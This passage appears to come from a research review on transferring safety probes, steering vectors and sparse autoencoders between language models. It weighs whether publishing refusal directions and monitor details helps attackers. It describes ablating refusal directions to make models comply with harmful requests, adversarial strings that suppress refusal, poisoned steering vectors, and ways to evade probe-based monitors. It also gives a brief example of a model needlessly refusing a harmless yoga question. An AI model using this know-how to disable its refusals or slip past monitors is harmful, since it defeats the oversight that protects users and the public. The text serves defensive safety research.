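Someone with access to the target model could instead label some examples and train a probe on that model directly. Alpman and Altun calculated that matching the transferred probe this way would take at most 4 labelled examples on XSTest, 19 on hh-rlhf, 21 on TruthfulQA and 57 on MATH-500. A second run gave about 6, 28, 13 and 53, so these numbers are only rough. Averaging the probes transferred from several families raised the number of labels needed to match them to more than 64 on hh-rlhf and MATH-500, but only to 6 on XSTest.

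These numbers are small enough that a person could write four labelled prompts in a few minutes and 57 in an afternoon. Alpman and Altun recommend retraining on the target whenever the original labelled texts are available, and see transfer as useful mainly when those texts are private or deleted. Starting from the transferred direction and adjusting it with up to 16 labels gave a clear improvement on only one of the four tasks.

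A transferred direction may work better on kinds of harm that the new labels don't cover. Using 4 to 64 labelled prompts from the target model, Bosco and Srinivasan (2026), in *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention*, compared a transferred direction with one fitted from the target's labels alone. They tested both on a category of harm that was missing from those prompts. The transferred direction had the higher AUC at every budget, by 0.03 to 0.05. With false alarms at 5%, it caught 74% of the harmful prompts, compared with 63% for the other direction. The advantage disappeared when the test prompts resembled the labelled ones. The comparison also favours transfer because the source direction came from a large labelled set.

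### Why a closer fit can transfer a probe less well

A rotation can't stretch or shrink anything, so it fits the neutral sentences rather badly, while more flexible maps fit much better. Alpman and Altun compared five kinds of map fitted on 20,000 sentences. The second column shows how close the mapped activations came to the real ones on new sentences, and the last column compares the transferred direction with the target's own difference in means.

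| Map | Cosine on new sentences | Mean AUC, four tasks | Cosine with the target's own direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation | 0.65 | 0.891 | 0.43 |
| Ridge regression | 0.80 | 0.871 | 0.09 |
| Kernel ridge regression | 0.81 | 0.875 | 0.14 |
| Rotation plus a small neural network | 0.76 | 0.877 | 0.13 |
| Neural network alone | 0.79 | 0.852 | 0.07 |

The rotation has the worst fit but gives the best probes, because other maps can lower their error by shrinking whatever they can't predict. Suppose activations along some direction have a variance of 1 in both models, but correlate at only 0.3 over neutral sentences. A rotation carries the value over unchanged, with an average squared error of 2 − 2 × 0.3 = 1.4. Multiplying the value by 0.3 lowers the error to 1 − 0.3² = 0.91. Along a direction with a correlation of 0.9, the best multiplier is 0.9, so the value shrinks only slightly.

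If these are the second and first axes of the four-point example, and the labelled texts occupy matching positions in the two models, the best-fitting map changes the probe's weights from (1, −1) to (0.9, −0.3). Harmless B then scores 2.4 before the offset is added, above harmful C's 1.8, so the AUC falls from 1 to 0.75. This happens because the map has shrunk a direction that hardly matters for neutral sentences but that the probe needed to cancel out irrelevant variation.

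The measurements fit this account. More than 97% of the variance of the neutral sentences lay in the strongest quarter of directions, but 20% of the TruthfulQA probe's squared weight and 40% of the MATH-500 probe's lay outside that quarter. Ridge regression multiplied the strongest quarter by 0.88 on average and the weakest quarter by 0.12, while the rotation scaled both equally.

The AUCs differ by only about 0.01 to 0.04, although the cosines differ by a factor of three to seven. On MATH-500 with 600 sentences, the rotated probe had a cosine of only about 0.13 with the target's own probe but kept about 95% of its above-chance AUC. So a successful transfer recovers the target probe's rankings much more closely than its weights.

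Sudakov, Bar-Shalom and colleagues (2026) got better results with flexible maps in *Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps*. They trained a small network to rebuild each layer of one model from several layers of the other, with weights that depend on the prompt. Across 42 ordered pairs of seven models from three families, a probe for wrong answers to trivia questions had an average AUC of 0.66 to 0.69 after transfer, depending on the models' relative sizes, compared with 0.65 to 0.66 for the best alternatives. None of those alternatives was a plain rotation, so the result doesn't contradict Alpman and Altun. It shows that choosing which layers to match can help, which a comparison at one fixed depth would miss.

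### Where transferred probes fail

Transfer fails most clearly for probes that predict a model's own behavior. Alpman and Altun trained probes to predict sycophancy, defined here as the model changing its answer to agree with the user. Logistic probes trained on the target model had an AUC of 0.82, compared with 0.62 for transferred ones. For difference-in-means probes, the AUC fell from 0.78 to 0.71.

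Part of the problem is that models yield to the user on different questions. A probe that perfectly predicts when Llama will yield is still wrong about Gemma whenever the two behave differently. When the user's view contradicted the answer that both models gave on their own, the models reacted the same way in only 70% of cases, not much more than expected by chance. On these prompts, disagreement between the models explained 98% of the loss for the difference in means, and the rotation itself caused almost none of it. Over all the test prompts, disagreement explained only 31%. For logistic probes, a good part of the loss came from the direction on both sets of prompts.

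Probes for deception or hidden goals would presumably have the same difficulty, since they too concern what a particular model does. A probe for harmful requests is easier to carry over, because a request is harmful whichever model receives it.

The choice of neutral sentences also matters. One test used probes trained on one collection of prompt injections (instructions hidden in a text to hijack the model) and applied them to another collection. The AUC was 0.78 when the rotations were fitted on SQuAD prose, and 0.89 when they were fitted on the same number of texts drawn from prose, code, dialogue and several languages.

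Transferred probes need their thresholds reset, as probes do after an ordinary update. With thresholds set on a different kind of text, transferred probes raised false alarms on 31% of the safe XSTest prompts, and the target model's own probes did little better at 27%. After Alpman and Altun reset the threshold on similar safe prompts to give a 5% false-alarm rate, the transferred probes caught 81% of unsafe prompts and the target model's own probes caught 86%.

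Transferred probes also held up less well under attack. When an attacker could try 20 variations of each prompt injection, the transferred probe caught half of the attacks at a 1% false alarm rate, compared with 83% for the target model's own probe. The transferred probe's AUC fell only from 0.99 to 0.95. Documents of about 4,000 tokens were hard for both kinds of probe, so that weakness probably has little to do with the transfer.

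### Steering vectors follow a different rule

A probe and a steering vector transform differently between two models unless the map between the models is a rotation. Suppose an activation x in model A corresponds to y = (2x₁, x₂) in model B. Adding the steering vector (1, 1) to x adds (2, 1) to y, so the steering vector becomes (2, 1). A probe with weights (1, 1) computes x₁ + x₂, which equals ½y₁ + y₂, so its weights become (½, 1). The probe and steering vector have the same direction in model A, but their cosine similarity in model B is 0.8.

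A steering vector v becomes Pv, where the matrix P maps activations from model A to model B. A probe w becomes Qᵀw, where Q maps activations from B back to A. If P is a rotation, Q is its inverse and both rules give the same result.

Sadeghi and Becker applied each rule to its own kind of direction. They fitted ridge regressions between a Llama, a Qwen and a Gemma model on 12,800 neutral texts, then carried over directions for truthfulness and sentiment, which gave twelve comparisons. The carried-over probes kept 81 to 91% of the above-chance AUC of the target model's own probes. The carried-over differences in means kept 44 to 93% of the steering effect of the target's own, measured at equal disturbance to unrelated text. In eleven of the twelve comparisons, the difference in means kept a smaller share than the probe.

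By criteria set in advance, nine of the twelve comparisons were inconclusive, mostly because the steering effect was neither clearly preserved nor clearly lost. The gap between the probes and steering also looks larger than it is, because AUC changes little near its ceiling. The probes kept 65 to 79% of the separation between the classes, which was still more than steering kept of its effect in nine comparisons. Some of the loss in steering may come from the maps, which fitted the texts about truthfulness and sentiment worse than the neutral texts.

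### Conflicting results on steering

Alpman and Altun studied only reading because their preliminary attempts at writing to the target had failed the criteria they set in advance. They mention this in one sentence, without figures. They had tried to write back whole rotated activations or weights, which is more demanding than adding or removing one direction.

Other papers report success. Bosco and Srinivasan carried refusal directions from two transformers, Llama and Mistral, to models with different architectures. Falcon-Mamba and RWKV-6 update a running state as they process text instead of using attention, and Zamba2 combines the two approaches. The table gives the share of harmful requests that led to an unsafe answer before any change, after removing the transferred refusal direction, and after removing a random direction carried over by the same rotation.

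| Target | Source | Before | Refusal direction removed | Random direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon-Mamba | Llama | 10.5% | 44.0% | 9.0% |
| Falcon-Mamba | Mistral | 10.5% | 45.0% | 9.5% |
| RWKV-6 | Llama | 3.0% | 54.7% | 32.3% |
| Zamba2, running-state part | Llama | 8.9% | 93.3% | 22.8% |
| Zamba2, attention part | Llama | 8.9% | 16.7% | 8.9% |

In Falcon-Mamba, removing the transferred direction had about the same effect as removing the model's own (44.0% compared with 41.5%). In RWKV-6, more than half of the apparent effect would have occurred with a random direction unrelated to refusal, which is why such controls are necessary.

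Bosco and Srinivasan argue that a rotation can't create the target's refusal direction, so the two models must share it. The argument is weaker than it sounds, because they fitted the rotation on harmful and harmless prompts. The contrast between those two groups therefore makes up a large part of M, and the best rotation will tend to align one model's contrast with the other's. A rotation can align any single pair of directions, even if the models represent harm differently.

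The better evidence comes from leaving out a whole category of harm. In the hardest category, a transferred probe had an AUC of 0.75, compared with 0.78 for the target's own probe, and the two AUCs rose and fell together across eight categories. Fitting the rotation on mismatched pairs of prompts lowered the transferred probe's AUC to 0.33. The models therefore seem to share more than one axis. But anyone who has run harmful and harmless prompts through the target can already compute its refusal direction directly.

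Sudakov and colleagues avoided this problem by training their maps on general instructions. Refusal vectors transferred with their map weakened refusals more than vectors transferred with the other maps, on all three sets of harmful requests they tried. Their baselines were no steering and steering with a model's own refusal vector.

Two papers from June 2025 transferred directions between models within one family, which share a tokenizer and much of their training data. In *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis* (Bello, Das and colleagues, 2025), a refusal vector carried between the 2-billion and 9-billion-parameter Gemma-2 models worked about as well as the recipient's own. That test scored only 15 responses at each steering strength, though on a wider set of multiple-choice questions the transferred vectors also had effects close to those of the larger model's own vectors. *Transferring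 Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (Chen, Merullo and colleagues, 2025) transferred vectors between the same two models to steer the language of the reply. These worked well for some languages and poorly for others, and vectors for following formatting instructions did worse.

| Study | Models | Map, and texts used to fit it | Steering compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpman and Altun | Four families | Rotation, neutral sentences | Preset criteria |
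| Sadeghi and Becker | Three families | Ridge regression, neutral texts | Target's own vector at equal disturbance |
| Bosco and Srinivasan | Transformers to other architectures | Rotation, harmful and harmless prompts | Target's own and random directions |
| Sudakov and colleagues | Three families | Neural network over all layers, general instructions | Own vector, no steering, other maps |
| Bello and colleagues | Two sizes of Gemma-2 | Linear map with offset, general text and chat | Target's own vector |
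| Chen and colleagues | Two sizes of Gemma-2 | Linear map with offset, general text | Target's own vector, no steering |

These differences explain much of the conflict. The strongest results are for refusal, where researchers count how often a model refuses or complies, and even an imprecise intervention can switch it from one to the other. Sadeghi and Becker used a graded measure at a fixed level of disturbance and found partial and variable transfer. The one outright failure involved writing much more than a single direction. On this evidence, a steering vector from another family often has some of its intended effect, but it isn't reliable without testing in the target model.

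### Moving a whole sparse autoencoder

An SAE needs both transfer rules at once, since its encoder detects features and its decoder writes them. Chen and colleagues move one from a small model to a larger one by sending each activation of the larger model down to the small one, applying the SAE there, and sending the result back up. If the downward map is xP↓ + b↓ and the upward map is xP↑ + b↑, the three steps combine into a new SAE:

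W′_enc = P↓W_enc,  b′_enc = b↓W_enc + b_enc,
W′_dec = W_decP↑,  b′_dec = b_decP↑ + b↑.

The transferred SAE was better than a random SAE but clearly worse than one trained on the larger model, partly because it can only read and write in as many dimensions as the small model has. It was more useful as a starting point for further training, where it saved about 30 to 50% of the computation in a pair of Pythia models.

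Features also differ in how well they transfer. Chen and colleagues separated structural features, such as one that responds to the last comma in a list, from semantic ones, such as one that responds to food. Structural features transferred fairly consistently, while semantic ones tended to transfer either well or badly. A feature for harmful requests would count as semantic, so a label that fits it in one model may not fit it in another. Chen and colleagues tested transfer only within model families and left transfer between families for later work.

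### Both models have to be open to the person fitting the map

Each of these maps comes from both models' activations on the same texts. Sudakov and colleagues therefore say that their method works for open models, or for closed ones if the provider applies it. A provider can carry its probes from an old model to a new one, even if the architectures differ. An outsider can carry a published direction from one open model to another, and could carry it to a closed model if that model's weights leaked.

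An outsider who can only send text to a closed model has no bᵢ to put into M and can't work out the axes of the model's hidden layers from its outputs. The rotation therefore can't carry a direction over to a fully closed model, however well it works between open ones.

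## What does a published direction add for someone who could rebuild it?

One argument for publishing a direction is that it usually adds little to what an attacker can already do. To invert a direction, an attacker has to change the model's activations, which normally requires the weights. Attackers who have the weights can make the most use of the direction, but they gain the least from its publication because they can usually refit it from public examples.

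The argument fits the refusal direction well. It is weaker for probes trained on examples that outsiders can't get, for large collections of SAEs, and for a probe's exact weights and threshold. It also doesn't account for people who download a published vector in good faith and make their own models less safe by using it.

### Changing activations without the weights

Mishra and colleagues proved that text almost never produces exactly the same activation as steering, but this doesn't rule out a similar effect. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), Arditi, Obeso and colleagues studied an adversarial string that made Qwen 1.8B, a small chat model, comply with harmful requests when appended to them. They ran 128 harmful requests alone, with this string, and with a random string of the same length. The adversarial string lowered the cosine similarity between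 the last token's activation and the model's refusal direction to about the level of harmless requests, while the random string left it unchanged.

So a user who can only send prompts can sometimes suppress a direction, although this was shown with one string on one model. Knowing the direction would help someone look for such strings only if they could compute activations in that model or a closely related one, which users of a fully closed model can't do.

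A provider can also let users change activations without giving them the weights. In December 2024 Goodfire, a company that builds interpretability tools, offered Llama 3.3 70B over the internet together with an SAE. Users could turn individual features up or down, as McGrath, Balsam and colleagues (2024) describe in *Mapping the Latent Space of Llama 3.3 70B*. Goodfire chose which features to offer and left out those it considered harmful. If a service accepted any vector a user supplied, a published direction would help people who could never have computed it. The argument therefore depends on who can change activations, rather than on who has the weights.

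To evade a probe, an attacker needs only a text that scores below the threshold and does not have to invert the direction. Checking a text's score privately still requires computing its activations.

### Refusal, rebuilt from public examples

Arditi and colleagues found refusal directions in 13 open chat models from five families, with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. For each model, they recorded activations on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions from existing research datasets, and computed the difference between the two groups' mean activations at several layers and token positions. They then used 32 more instructions of each kind to pick the difference that controlled refusal best.

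The unmodified models refused nearly all of 100 harmful test requests. Removing the chosen direction made them refuse less often and give unsafe answers, while adding it made them refuse harmless requests. Gemma 7B, for example, declined to list the health benefits of yoga because yoga could be dangerous. Removing the direction did little damage to other abilities. In the largest model of each family, scores on three standard tests of knowledge and reasoning changed by at most 1.5 points.

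Arditi and colleagues also considered whether publishing their work would do harm. They estimated that their method could remove refusal from a 70-billion-parameter model for less than $5 in computing. It was simpler than fine-tuning, which people already used to do this, because it needed no examples of harmful answers. They concluded that it lowered the bar "marginally" and didn't substantially change the risk of releasing a model's weights.

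Refitting a direction on slightly different data tends to give a similar result. In *RAPTOR*, Gao, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested this on three models and six properties, including sentiment, sarcasm and hate speech. They refitted each direction 20 times, each time leaving out a random 20% of the labelled examples. At the most stable layer, the refitted directions typically had a cosine of about 1.00 with one another, both for the difference in means and for their own type of probe. Averaged over all layers, the cosine for their probe was typically 0.90.

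This test is easier than the task an outsider would face, because any two of the reduced sets share most of their examples. Someone who collected different examples might get a less similar direction.

An outsider may not need to match a steering vector closely, because quite different vectors can have nearly the same effect. When Venkatesh and Kurapath tried 50 random perpendicular additions to each of their ten steering vectors, the average change in the trait was negligible for seven vectors and 0.24 to 0.29 standard deviations for the other three, so the room for error has limits.

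### What spread afterwards

People were sharing open models without refusals well before Arditi and colleagues published their finding about refusal in June 2024. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) identified 11,598 such models among more than 700,000 on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models. 42 new ones appeared in April 2023, and 872 in March 2025. The finding can't have started this growth, although it may have added to it later.

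Automation seems to have had a larger effect. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) counted 3,471 original modified models published between January 2024 and early March 2026. People published about 89 a month for the first 22 months. In November 2025, a free tool reduced the work to a single command, and people published about 338 a month over the next four and a half months. In the tool's first month, people used it to make more than half of the new models.

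Before the tool appeared, people needed a working knowledge of a model's internals to find and remove refusal directions, even though that knowledge had been public for well over a year. The difference between being able to rebuild something and having it ready to use can therefore be large, which weakens the argument for publishing. An attacker who could refit a direction in an afternoon may never bother, and a packaged version removes the need to.

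However, the evidence doesn't show that a lack of published vectors was holding people back. A vector generally has to be fitted again for each new model. Instead, people spread software that automated this work and finished models that anyone could run.

The counts are also rough measures of harm. 10a Labs used a language model to classify the entries and didn't check the results against human judgement. Fine-tuning had removed refusals from some of the models, and new open models appeared throughout the period. Applications that used the modified models began to multiply in mid-2025, before the tool existed and at about the time they became easy to install.

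Whatever the cause, the spread would be hard to reverse, because deleting an original leaves its repackaged copies in place. 10a Labs found 8,164 such copies, about 2.4 for every original, and many were in other people's accounts.

### One vector is neither the whole mechanism nor the only route

A published refusal vector would matter more if it were the only way to control refusal. In *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (October 2026), Wang, Miehling and colleagues tested how many directions are needed to control refusal. They call a behaviour t-dimensional if t directions are enough both to cause it and to suppress it, fewer don't work as well, and more add little. They tested sets of one, two, three and five directions on two small models, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.1-8B.

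In both models, a single direction was enough to control refusals that come from safety training. Wang and colleagues extracted directions in three ways, and all three gave effective control in Qwen, while two did in Llama. Withholding one vector would therefore leave others that work.

They also studied general refusal, using an instruction to refuse everything, including harmless questions about physics. Even five directions didn't reliably control this behavior. Removing them had little effect in Llama, while in Qwen it changed the refusals but also made the answers incoherent. Removing the safety directions also did little to stop these general refusals. Some other set of five directions might have worked, since the three extraction methods don't cover every possibility, and each test used only 50 prompts.

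An earlier result from Arditi and colleagues is consistent with this. After they removed refusal from Llama-2 7B, it gave harmful answers to 79.9% of the requests in a standard test, but to only 22.6% when they restored its default instructions, which tell it to avoid harmful content. They suggest that the model had lost its trained refusals but could still follow an instruction to refuse. Such instructions protect a service whose provider controls them, but someone running the model themselves can delete them.

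Different kinds of refusal do have something in common. In *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) compared refusals due to missing knowledge with refusals for safety. For example, a request for a phone number might name a fictional person or a real person whose number is private. They wrote 213 sets of prompts, each with an answerable version of both requests. In six models, the directions for the two kinds of refusal had a cosine similarity of 0.70 to 0.79 at the layer where it was highest.

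Probes trained on safety refusals classified knowledge refusals with 80 to 86% accuracy, but probes trained on knowledge refusals classified safety refusals with only 58 to 63% accuracy. A published direction for one kind of refusal may therefore reveal either a good deal or very little about another kind.

Developers may be able to influence how much a single direction controls. *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (2026) reports that training a model to begin its refusals in more varied ways can spread refusal over more dimensions and weaken attacks that remove one direction.

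### Directions that outsiders can't easily rebuild

Refitting depends on having suitable examples. Someone who had only harmless B and harmful C from the four example points would subtract (4, 4) from (2, 0) and get (−2, −4). This direction has an AUC of 0.25 on all four points, which is worse than guessing. The published probe, with weights (1, −1), has an AUC of 1, so it would help this person a lot.

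Public examples of general harmfulness are plentiful, and a probe trained on a few dozen labelled examples can match one carried over from another model. But a probe for a specialized danger, such as weapons research, may depend on texts that the developer keeps secret because they are dangerous themselves. Publishing the probe's weights would not reveal those texts, but it would convey some of the judgement of the experts who labelled them. No study cited here has measured how much this would help an attacker.

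A probe's exact weights and threshold are also hard to rebuild. A refitted probe may rank texts in nearly the same order as the original, but the two can disagree about texts near the threshold. An outsider who had the model's weights, the probe's weights and the threshold could check privately whether any text would raise an alarm. Without the threshold, they would have to guess it or test texts on the live service, where the provider can see them. The threshold is a single number that the provider can easily change, and Shire and Kim's results suggest it may need changing after an update anyway.

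Closed fine-tunes of open models are a less important exception than they seem. A direction from the fine-tune would be new to an outsider who has only the base model, but they couldn't use it to change the fine-tune without its weights. If the weights leaked, they could fit the direction themselves.

Publication would help an attacker more with choosing among known directions. Galichin and colleagues' refusal features worked poorly in a chat model when they were chosen using its base model's activations. If a developer published a list of the features that work in a closed chat model, and the weights later leaked, an attacker would avoid that mistake.

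### The cost of sparse autoencoders

SAEs are the usual example of something that outsiders lack the computing resources to rebuild. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan et al., 2024) contrasts them with probes and steering vectors, which take little computation to produce. The release, for Google's Gemma 2 models, contained more than 400 SAEs with over 30 million features. Training them took over 20% of the computation used to train GPT-3 and about 20 pebibytes of stored activations. Google DeepMind (2024) also compared the computation to that used to train the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model, putting it at about 15%. For the next release, which covered Gemma 3, Google DeepMind (2025) reported about 110 petabytes of stored data, roughly five times as much.

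A fifth of the compute used to train GPT-3 would cost roughly $108,000, before storage, failed runs and salaries. Training GPT-3 is usually estimated to have taken about 3.1 × 10²³ operations, and a fifth of that is 6.2 × 10²². An H100, a common data-centre chip, would take about 43,000 hours to do this at 400 trillion useful operations a second, priced here at $2.50 an hour. A company or a government could easily pay this, but most individuals couldn't.

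However, an attacker interested in one model may need only one SAE at one layer, which is far cheaper.

- *Aligned Training* (2026) trained SAEs for two small models on 50 million tokens, in about 13 minutes each on one H100.
- *SAEPO* (2026) used 8.1 GPU-hours for an SAE on a 1.7-billion-parameter model.
- *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) needed about 3 hours on an H100 for 300 million tokens and about 12 hours for 1.5 billion.
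- *Teach the Way It Thinks* (2026) used 116 and 352 hours on A100s, an older chip, for wide SAEs on two models with fewer than two billion parameters.

At the same assumed price, these range from under a dollar to about $880. *Your LLM, Your Style* (2026) trained SAEs with 131,072 features for models of 7 and 8 billion parameters on a single GPU each, so larger models don't necessarily require a cluster.

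The cheaper SAEs were trained on much less text than the Gemma Scope SAEs, which used 4 to 16 billion tokens each, so they may be worse. An outsider would also have to work out what the features mean. Still, cost is a serious barrier only for a collection covering every layer, or for very large models.

Goodfire tried to reduce the risk by publishing an incomplete list. It removed about 30% of the features from its SAE for Llama 3.1 8B and 3.5% from the one for Llama 3.3 70B. These figures include features that never became active, so the share it considered harmful was smaller. Goodfire offers the removed features to safety researchers on request.

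Removing a feature from the list doesn't remove the property from the model, so someone with the weights could still look for it with a difference in means. The filter therefore mainly restricts people who use Goodfire's hosted service or don't know what to look for. McGrath and colleagues argued in 2024 that even unfiltered SAEs for the leading open models wouldn't meaningfully affect risks such as biological weapons because the models weren't capable enough, but that argument weakens as open models improve.

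### What each artefact adds

The table lists what an attacker would gain from each item a developer might publish. "Measured" means an experiment or count supports the entry, and "inferred" means the entry follows from the arguments above but has not been tested directly.

| Published item | Has the weights | Has the base of a closed fine-tune | Closed model, visible blocking | Closed model, silent logging |
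|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method | A lot, especially once automated (measured) | A base-model probe that ranks texts well in the successor too (measured) | Little; observed decisions can train a surrogate (measured) | Little (inferred) |
| Training data | A lot if no public examples exist, otherwise little (inferred) | The same (inferred) | Better examples for a surrogate (inferred) | Better examples for a surrogate, with no way to check it (inferred) |
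| Probe weights | Exact scores instead of approximate ones (inferred) | Approximate scores at best (inferred) | Almost nothing without activations (inferred) | Almost nothing without activations (inferred) |
| Threshold | With the probe weights, exact verdicts in private (inferred) | Little, because thresholds carry over badly (measured) | Little, because blocking already gives clues (inferred) | Almost nothing without scores (inferred) |
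| Steering vector | Little if public examples exist (measured for refusal) | Usable on the base; on the successor only after a leak (inferred) | Nothing unless the service allows steering (inferred) | Nothing unless the service allows steering (inferred) |
| SAE | Saves from minutes to thousands of GPU-hours (measured costs) | Candidate directions, but a poor basis for choosing among them (measured) | Nothing unless the service allows steering (inferred) | Nothing unless the service allows steering (inferred) |

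Most of the measured entries concern people who have the weights of some model, since researchers can run those experiments themselves. The entries for closed models rest largely on users being unable to read or change activations. The threshold and the probe weights also matter more together than separately, so a developer could publish only one of them.

### Risks to people who download vectors

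Published vectors can also harm people who use them as intended. Someone might download a vector to make a model sound more self-aware or format its answers as lists, and end up with a model that complies with harmful requests.

Steering can make a model less safe by accident. In *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026) applied vectors for traits such as openness and sycophancy to six models. They measured how often the models gave unsafe answers to harmful requests, with or without simple jailbreak wording. Depending on the vector, this rate rose by up to 57 percentage points or fell by up to 50. In one 14-billion-parameter model, steering towards self-awareness raised it from 4% to 42%, and adding a simple jailbreak raised it to 80%.

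A vector's angle to the refusal direction was a good guide to its effect on safety, unlike the name of its trait. In five of the six models, vectors that pointed away from refusal made the model less safe, with correlations of −0.92 to −0.95. The smallest model showed no clear relationship. *Steering Externalities* (2026) offers an explanation for the harm. Steering can make a model less likely to begin with a refusal, and a model that has started to comply tends to continue.

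If overlap with refusal causes the problem, removing the refusal direction from the vector should fix it. Li and Kasneci (2026), in *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, tested this on three models, using vectors for three traits and seven kinds of harmful prompt. They also trained a correction for each vector by searching for the direction whose removal best restored refusals while keeping the vector's intended effect. The table gives the average share of harmful requests that led to unsafe answers, with the worst case in brackets.

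| Steering | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-14B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.5% (43.5%) | 9.0% (20.6%) | 1.5% (4.7%) |
| Original vector | 35.0% (63.5%) | 26.8% (59.5%) | 12.5% (51.2%) |
| Refusal direction removed from the vector | 33.6% (61.4%) | 18.8% (35.9%) | 10.8% (51.4%) |
| Trained correction | 15.7% (29.5%) | 7.5% (20.3%) | 2.3% (8.3%) |

Removing the refusal direction undid only 13%, 45% and 15% of the average increase in the three models. The trained correction brought the average back to its original level or below in both Qwen models, and close to it in Llama. These results are further evidence that the standard refusal direction is only part of what keeps a model safe.

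Someone can also deliberately make a vector less safe. In *Steering Vectors are an Adversarial Attack Surface*, Aidakhmetov, Crisostomi and colleagues (2026) made small changes to the example texts from which users compute a shared vector. In eight tests on two open models, the models gave unsafe answers to 20 to 55% of harmful requests with the altered vectors, 19 to 51 percentage points more than with the original ones. The altered vectors still produced their labelled behavior about as well as the originals.

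A user could recompute such a vector from the published texts and get exactly the same result without detecting the tampering, because the problem is in the texts. In this case, removing the refusal direction recovered about 82% of the lost safety. This probably worked better than in Li and Kasneci's tests because the attack had targeted that direction, whereas accidental damage can lie in other directions.

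People who use a downloaded vector have to be able to change the model's activations, so most of them can run their own checks. Those checks need to include comparing the model's responses to harmful requests with and without the vector, because the altered vectors passed the test on harmless prompts.

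## Can the method be public if the direction is secret?

A developer could publish everything about a probe except its direction. Keeping an ordinary probe's direction secret gives little protection, because outsiders with the same model and similar examples can train a probe that gives similar results. A random direction is different because nothing public determines it. Researchers have trained models to use such a direction, and the resulting monitor was harder to evade than an ordinary probe. But they tested it only against attackers who never learn when the monitor has flagged something.

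### Kerckhoffs's principle

The idea of a public method with a secret key comes from cryptography. In 1883, August Kerckhoffs published six requirements for military ciphers, one of which was that the enemy could steal the system without causing trouble. Claude Shannon later put this as "the enemy knows the system". *Kerckhoffs' Principle* (Petitcolas, 2023) gives the modern version, which is that a system's security must depend only on the choice of its keys, and designers should treat everything else as public knowledge.

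Kerckhoffs also required that keys be easy to change. Petitcolas generalizes from the two requirements that every secret is a possible point of failure, so a system should have few secrets and they should be easy to replace.

For a safety monitor, this means assuming that attackers know the layer, the training data and how the provider sets the threshold. The monitor still needs a secret that they can't work out from those facts.

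### Why an ordinary probe has no key

The model's activations and the labelled examples determine a probe's weights, so anyone who has both can repeat the training. But different examples can produce quite different weights. Wehner and Fritz (2025), in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, trained ten toxicity probes on a small Gemma model, each on its own sample of 500 responses. The average cosine between the probes was only 0.25, whereas Gao and colleagues' refitted directions, which shared most of their examples, had cosines close to 1.

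The probes in Wehner and Fritz's experiments detected toxicity about equally well. After an ordinary fine-tuning run, three groups of separately trained probes had AUCs between 0.957 and 0.974. A cosine of 0.25 therefore may not mean that the weights are a fairly good secret.

Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte (2026), in *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity*, explain how both can be true. Plain cosine counts even weights that can't affect a verdict, so the three researchers weight the comparison by the covariance matrix Σ of the activations:

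cos_Σ(u, w) = uᵀΣw / √(uᵀΣu · wᵀΣw)

The two measures rank the alternatives to the probe (1, −1, 0) in opposite orders on the four example texts, which all have a third coordinate of zero.

| Weights | Plain cosine with (1, −1, 0) | Weighted cosine | Separates harmful from harmless |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, −1, 5) | 0.27 | 1.00 | Yes, with identical scores |
| (1, −0.4, 0) | 0.92 | 0.64 | No |

Ying and colleagues tested this on three models and 24 datasets. They applied probes trained on one dataset to another and compared them with a probe trained on the second. The weighted cosine explained more than 93% of the variation in AUC in every setting, while plain cosine explained as little as 6% in one. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026), the activations effectively filled fewer than 100 of 8,192 dimensions. Two probes can therefore differ in thousands of dimensions and still agree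 on nearly every text.

Some methods recover more similar directions. In *Invariant Atoms* (2026), directions from separate training runs on the same model matched with average cosines of 0.66 to 0.77, compared with about 0.05 for random directions. The runs began from the same starting point, which may have increased the similarity.

Much of what a provider hides by withholding the direction w has no effect on the probe's verdicts, and an outsider with the model can refit the part that does. If the model is closed, keeping its weights secret also protects the probe, because an outsider can't compute the activations without them. That protection is weaker for a fine-tune of an open model, since probes trained on the base model usually transfer to the fine-tune.

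### Drawing the direction from a key

*Robust Safety Monitoring of Language Models via Activation Watermarking* (Aremu, Ognev and colleagues, March 2026) proposed giving the monitor a real key. A watermark is a hidden signal that only someone with the key can detect. Watermarks usually go into a model's text or images, but this one goes into its activations, and only when a response breaks the provider's policy.

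The provider uses a secret number, the key, to seed a random number generator. The generator draws d numbers from a normal distribution, which make up the vector w. This keyed direction has no connection to harmfulness, or to anything else in the model, until the provider trains the model to use it.

The provider then fine-tunes the model on labelled harmful and harmless responses. For each token t, let hₜ be the activation at a chosen layer, and measure its cosine with the keyed direction:

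cₜ = hₜ·w / (‖hₜ‖ ‖w‖)

Training minimises a loss with two parts. One part rewards a high cosine on harmful responses and penalises it on harmless ones. The other keeps the model's predictions close to those of a frozen copy of the original model. Added up over the tokens, the loss is

harmful response: Σₜ (KLₜ − λrₜcₜ)
harmless response: Σₜ (KLₜ + λrₜcₜ)

KLₜ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the model's probabilities for the next token have moved from the frozen copy's. The constant λ sets the watermark's strength. The weight rₜ rises steadily from 0 to 1, starting at the first harmful token of a harmful response or at the beginning of a harmless one. Later tokens count more because harmful responses tend to become more explicit as they go on.

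Suppose λ is 5 and a token is halfway up the ramp, so its weight is 0.5, with a cosine of 0.2 and a KL of 0.1. In a harmful response it contributes 0.1 − 5 × 0.5 × 0.2 = −0.4 to the loss, and in a harmless response it contributes 0.6. Training therefore raises the cosine in harmful responses and lowers it in harmless ones. The loss rewards harmless activations for pointing opposite to w, although Aremu and colleagues describe them as becoming perpendicular to it.

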